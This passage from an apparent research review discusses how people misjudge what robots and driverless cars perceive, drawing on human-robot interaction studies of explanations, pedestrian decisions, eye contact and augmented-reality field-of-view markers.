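Appearance may well affect these assumptions, as Thellman and Ziemke acknowledge. Tidoni, Holle and colleagues (2022) report in *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction* that people ascribe mental content differently to human-like and non-human-like agents. Pepper has a head, two eyes and two arms, so people may be more likely to assume that it has human senses than that a delivery robot does. Testing this would require several robots. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) compared three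 that varied in human-likeness, but it examined the explanations people expected from the robots, not what people thought the robots could perceive.

Real encounters also differ from videos because people can test a robot. They can wave at it or ask whether it can see them. Thellman and Ziemke expect their results to apply best when people have no time to do this and must rely on watching. The results therefore seem more applicable to a pedestrian in front of a moving car than to someone who shares a kitchen with a robot.

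### Do people assume that robots sense as humans do?

Some of the better evidence for an anthropocentric assumption comes from outside the curtain experiments. Participants in the cup study by Wang and colleagues assumed the robot had a human's field of view, and a correct belief about cameras can't explain that.

People may sometimes credit robots with human-like understanding as well. Thellman and de Graaf ran a separate online survey, also with 155 participants, using a video in which a person tries to trick Pepper by moving a ball while the robot is looking away. Only 19% of participants explained Pepper's behaviour by saying it believed it was being deceived. These participants were also less willing to accept seemingly unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task, so what people think a robot believes may affect how they treat it.

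In other settings, people expect less of a machine than of themselves. Participants in a study by Garcia, Chen and colleagues rated an AI system as less capable than themselves at classifying images of road signs, including ones that someone had maliciously altered or scrambled.

Interviews with users of semi-autonomous cars in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) suggest that people can hold several kinds of assumption about the same technology. One driver thought the car would stop when there were too many vehicles and pedestrians around for it to handle, much as a person might be overwhelmed. Some thought it couldn't detect certain kinds of objects. Another driver thought it could "extend their senses", for example by detecting a hidden pedestrian as they pulled out of a driveway. These ideas affected how people drove, and one man avoided using the autopilot in crowded tourist areas.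 The interviews didn't establish which drivers were right, but the drivers can't all have assumed that a car sees what a human driver would.

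## Consequences for explanation, safety and design

The drivers in those interviews had to guess what their cars could detect. A robot that can talk could instead report what it has detected. Suppose a warehouse robot stops in an aisle and a worker asks why. It replies, "I stopped because I saw the box." The reply is true and gives a reason in everyday terms, but whether it helps the worker depends on what she already knows about the robot.

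### What an explanation leaves out

When a robot stops and says a box is in its way, a warehouse worker has to know which box it means. If she moves a box on the floor when the robot was reacting to one that sticks out from a shelf, the robot will stay where it is and she will be more puzzled. This is why Thellman and de Graaf include the perceptual belief problem among seven open challenges for robots that explain themselves. Two human workers would probably clear up the confusion with a glance, but Thellman and de Graaf point out that such implicit ways of establishing what the other knows only partly work with robots.

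Suppose a robot stops and explains to a worker, "I saw the box." Even if she knows which box it means, she doesn't know what the robot will stop for next time. Some mobile robots detect obstacles with a laser that scans a flat plane a little above the floor. Such a robot will stop for a box but may drive into a tabletop, because only the table's thin legs cross that plane. If the worker takes the explanation at face value, she might conclude that the robot sees furniture as she does, and her mental model of the robot would be worse even though the explanation was true.

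A robot also can't volunteer what it has missed, because to report that it hadn't detected the tabletop, it would have to know the tabletop was there. But it can describe its blind spots in general terms or answer a question about a particular object. "I don't see a cup" would have been a useful reply to the person who asked for the cup.

A robot could list everything it has detected, but Thellman and de Graaf note that people don't want a complete account of a system's beliefs and goals. To choose the right things to tell a worker, the robot would have to work out what the worker has misunderstood. This requires a second-order belief, meaning a belief about the worker's beliefs, and they think robots arguably have no working ability to form those. The people in their survey who thought Pepper believed it was being deceived were therefore probably overestimating its abilities.

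Thellman and de Graaf also doubt that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties, can correct such mistakes. They suggest methods that learn from stored examples instead. Their evidence comes from computer models of how five-year-olds reason about beliefs, so it is unclear how far it applies to robots that talk to adults. Their survey gives less reason to worry about second-order beliefs than about perception, because most participants didn't mention deception.

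### The explanations people expect

In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Hana Kopecka and Jose Such asked 180 people in the UK what explanations they would expect from a household robot. Each person saw a picture of one of three robots: Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has an arm with a gripper, the humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which looks very much like a woman. The robots score about 10, 46 and 97 on a 100-point scale of human likeness. Each participant explained ten household actions, which produced 1,800 explanations.

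Most of the explanations cited a mental capacity, and the share rose from 64% for the Toyota robot to 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. These figures combine perception, thinking and desire, and a few feelings and choices. The trend was weak (rank correlation .18), and references to perception alone showed no significant trend. People seem to expect even a robot that looks like a machine to explain itself in mental terms.

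The wording of participants' explanations matters for the perceptual belief problem. The researchers counted "The fridge was empty" as perception, although it describes only the fridge. They also counted "It saw creases in the fabric", which suggests human vision. They classed statements that a robot's sensors had been triggered as technical rather than mental explanations. These were more common for the Toyota robot, perhaps because its appearance made people think of sensors rather than eyes.

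Kopecka and Such propose that robots could use explanations to correct people's mental models. A robot could state its perceptual beliefs, an idea they credit to Thellman and Ziemke's 2021 article. It could also use less human-sounding language when people might overestimate the robot. Kopecka and Such didn't test either method, and they note that the explanations people expect may not be the most useful.

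Having robots state their perceptual beliefs seems more promising than changing the words they use for perception. "My scanner detected a box" may discourage the worker from assuming human vision, but she wouldn't learn from it that the scanner will miss a tabletop. She would learn more from "I detected a box near the floor, but I can't detect anything above knee height", even if the robot said "see" instead of "detect".

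### Two kinds of error

People can overestimate or underestimate what a robot has perceived. Someone who wrongly believes a robot has detected them may step into its path, expecting it to stop, while someone who doesn't realize it has detected them may needlessly walk around it or press the emergency stop.

The anthropocentric assumption can lead people to trust a robot's perception too much or too little, so telling them to trust robots less would prevent some collisions but cause more needless avoidance. Needless intervention can also be dangerous, for example when a driver grabs the wheel from a car that has already detected an obstacle and begun to steer around it.

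The worse a collision would be compared with waiting, the more confident a pedestrian must be that a vehicle has detected her before she steps out. As a rough model, let p be her confidence, c the loss from waiting for the vehicle to pass, and L the loss from a collision. If the vehicle will hit her whenever it hasn't detected her, stepping out has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. It is worth doing only if this is less than c, so p must exceed 1 − c/L.

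If a bump from a slow delivery robot is 20 times as bad as waiting, a pedestrian needs to be 95% sure the robot will stop before she steps in front of it. If a collision with a car is a million times as bad as waiting, she needs to be 99.9999% sure the car will stop. Some knowledge of a delivery robot's sensors might make her 95% sure. Hardly any pedestrian could know enough about a car's sensors to be 99.9999% sure, so she has to rely on something else, such as seeing the car slow down.

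The laboratory studies of the perceptual belief problem measure predictions rather than accidents, and nobody was in the robot's way in Thellman and Ziemke's videos. Victor and Tivesten did record crashes on their test track, but those drivers may have misjudged what the car would do rather than what it had detected. To link the problem to injuries, researchers would need reports of real incidents that include what the person thought the robot had perceived.

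### Pedestrians and driverless cars

AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) found in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* that pedestrians can rarely see a driver's eyes. Driverless cars may therefore not make this problem much worse by removing the driver. The researchers photographed a car at distances of 5 to 30 metres in nine lighting conditions. In one online experiment, 180 people judged whether there was a driver, and in another, 180 judged where the driver was looking.

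In 71% of cases, participants answered that they couldn't see whether there was a driver. In 87%, they answered that they couldn't see where the driver was looking, and at 15 metres this figure was 91%. When they thought they could tell where the driver was looking, they were right only about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing between the two options.

A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers 15 metres in about 1.3 seconds. By the time a pedestrian can make out the driver's eyes, it is usually too late to use them in deciding whether to cross. AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that pedestrians mostly decide from the car's movement. Yet 66% of their participants said they tried to make eye contact with drivers, and 79% believed that pedestrians could do so through a windscreen, a figure that fell to 53% after the experiment.

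The photographs are less informative about cars that have almost stopped. In about 40% of responses at 5 metres, participants said they could see where the driver was looking, and a pedestrian has more time to look in front of a stationary car than in front of a moving one. Eye contact may therefore still help once a driver has stopped and the pedestrian wants to know whether it is safe to go.

Two earlier studies that AlAdawy and colleagues discuss seem to conflict on how pedestrians respond to a car without a driver. In one, most pedestrians decided when to cross in front of a seemingly driverless car from its behaviour alone, although 80% of those interviewed had noticed that the driver was missing. In the other, many people said they wouldn't cross in front of a driverless vehicle because nothing confirmed that it had seen them. This may be partly because people say they need eye contact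 more often than they use it.

Removing the driver probably takes away less information than people think. But pedestrians can still misjudge what a car has perceived, because it may slow down for a junction without having detected the person at the kerb. They have a lifetime's experience of what human drivers tend to notice but none of what a car's sensors detect, so the car's movement has to make this clear.

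### Showing people the robot's field of view

A designer who can't change what a robot perceives may be able to make its limits visible. Wang and colleagues tested this with 41 participants, who assembled a toy aeroplane using objects from a table in front of the robot Pepper. At each of four steps, participants needed one object. They said they wanted Pepper to hand it over if they thought the robot could see it, and that they would take it themselves if not.

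The participants wore an augmented-reality headset, which added computer graphics to their view of the room. Everyone completed one step without a marker, one with deepened eye sockets and one with blocks beside Pepper's eyes. For the final step, 21 people saw blocks extending from Pepper's head to the table, and the other 20 saw blocks on the table at the edges of Pepper's view.

| Marker | Correct guesses | Mean confidence (out of 7) | Confidence when wrong | Mean time |
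|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 5.7 | 5.6 | 9.6 s |
| Deepened eye sockets | 85% | 5.6 | 5.5 | 11.0 s |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 5.3 | 5.3 | 9.5 s |
| Extended blocks | 81% | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.6 s |
| Blocks on the table | 95% | 5.9 | not reported (one person) | 11.4 s |

The 66% accuracy without markers could have arisen without any knowledge of Pepper's vision. Two of the four objects were always in Pepper's view, one was always out of view, and the fourth was in view half the time, so someone who assumed that Pepper could see everything would have been right 62.5% of the time. The result therefore fits the anthropocentric assumption well. It is also compatible with guessing, because the evidence that accuracy exceeded 50% was inconclusive.

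The gains from the markers are also less certain than they look from the percentages, because each person made only one guess with each marker they saw. Wang and colleagues' follow-up tests compared each result with 50% rather than with the unmarked robot. A Fisher's exact test against the unmarked robot, ignoring that the same people took part in both conditions, gives p ≈ .07 for the eye sockets and p ≈ .01 for the blocks on the table. Participants also always saw the blocks last, after two other markers that may have taught them something about Pepper's view.

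People who guessed wrong were about as confident as everyone else, and the four who guessed wrong with the extended blocks were especially confident, averaging 6.5 out of 7. This matters for safety because someone who is sure what a robot can see has no reason to ask or wait, as an unsure person might.

Their comments suggest this was because they mistook the triangular panels, which were supposed to block off what Pepper couldn't see, for beams showing what it could see. The headset may have contributed, since it adds light to the scene and can't make a panel fully opaque. Objects behind the panels stayed visible and looked as if Pepper were lighting them up.

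Participants were also nearly five seconds faster with the extended blocks than with the blocks on the table. Some took time to work out what the blocks on the table had to do with Pepper's eyes. Participants rated their mental effort low for every marker, at 20 to 25 out of 100, so the extra time doesn't seem to have made the task feel harder. Wang and colleagues recommend markers like the blocks on the table for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

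All the participants came from the researchers' university, and their average age was 21. About half said they had experience with robots, and slightly more had used augmented reality. A factory worker who has never worn a headset might do worse. The markers showed how far Pepper could see to each side but left out its vertical field of view, which is also narrower than a human's.

### Signs, messages and experience

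Deepened eye sockets raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and the written messages in Thellman and Ziemke's Experiment 4 raised it by 19. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but these figures are no evidence that a visible sign works better than telling people. The choice may depend more on when people need the information. People who watched Pepper in Experiment 3 improved after seeing one response, but a pedestrian could be hit the first time she makes a mistake. A sign on the robot is there at the first encounter, whereas a message has to reach people beforehand and they have to remember it.

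Thellman and Ziemke suggested in 2020 that "white-cane solutions" might work better than verbal information, and said that nobody had systematically evaluated them. If the name refers to visible signs of what a robot can't perceive, deepened eye sockets would be a good example. A white cane works because people already know what it means, but the extended blocks had no established meaning, and four of the 21 people who saw them took them to mean the opposite of what was intended. A sign for robots might need to become a common standard before strangers could rely on it.

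A cue that shows people what a robot can see would have to work without a headset. Designers could build deeper eye sockets into the robot itself. Wang and colleagues are exploring other options, including projecting the edges of the robot's view onto the table and having Pepper raise its hands beside its eyes. A projector would let a whole group see the same lines, although the lines might be hard to see on a sunny street.

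Other researchers want to show more than the field of view. *Explainable OOHRI* (Wang, Kari and Abtahi, 2026) presents an augmented-reality interface that uses menus and colour coding to show which actions a robot can and can't perform. For someone who wants a cup, this may be more useful than knowing the camera's angle, because the robot may see the cup but be unable to reach it. In *Making Robot Ecologies Visible* (2026), Thellman, Riccardo Spagnuolo and others work toward a taxonomy of interfaces inspired by the psychologist James Gibson, who studied how animals perceive what their surroundings allow them to do.

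A more ambitious approach is for the robot to work out what each person misunderstands. *Estimating and Influencing User Mental Models of a Robot's Perceptual Capabilities* (2020) describes preliminary work on robots that estimate what people believe about the robots' perception and try to change those beliefs. The work uses a web-based game to test whether this is feasible. Such a robot could warn the warehouse worker about its laser only when she seemed to expect the robot to notice a tabletop. But it would need the kind of second-order belief that Thellman and de Graaf doubt robots have, and if it misread her, it might correct a mistake she hadn't made. Deeper eye sockets don't require the robot to know anything about her, but she couldn't learn about the tabletop problem from them.
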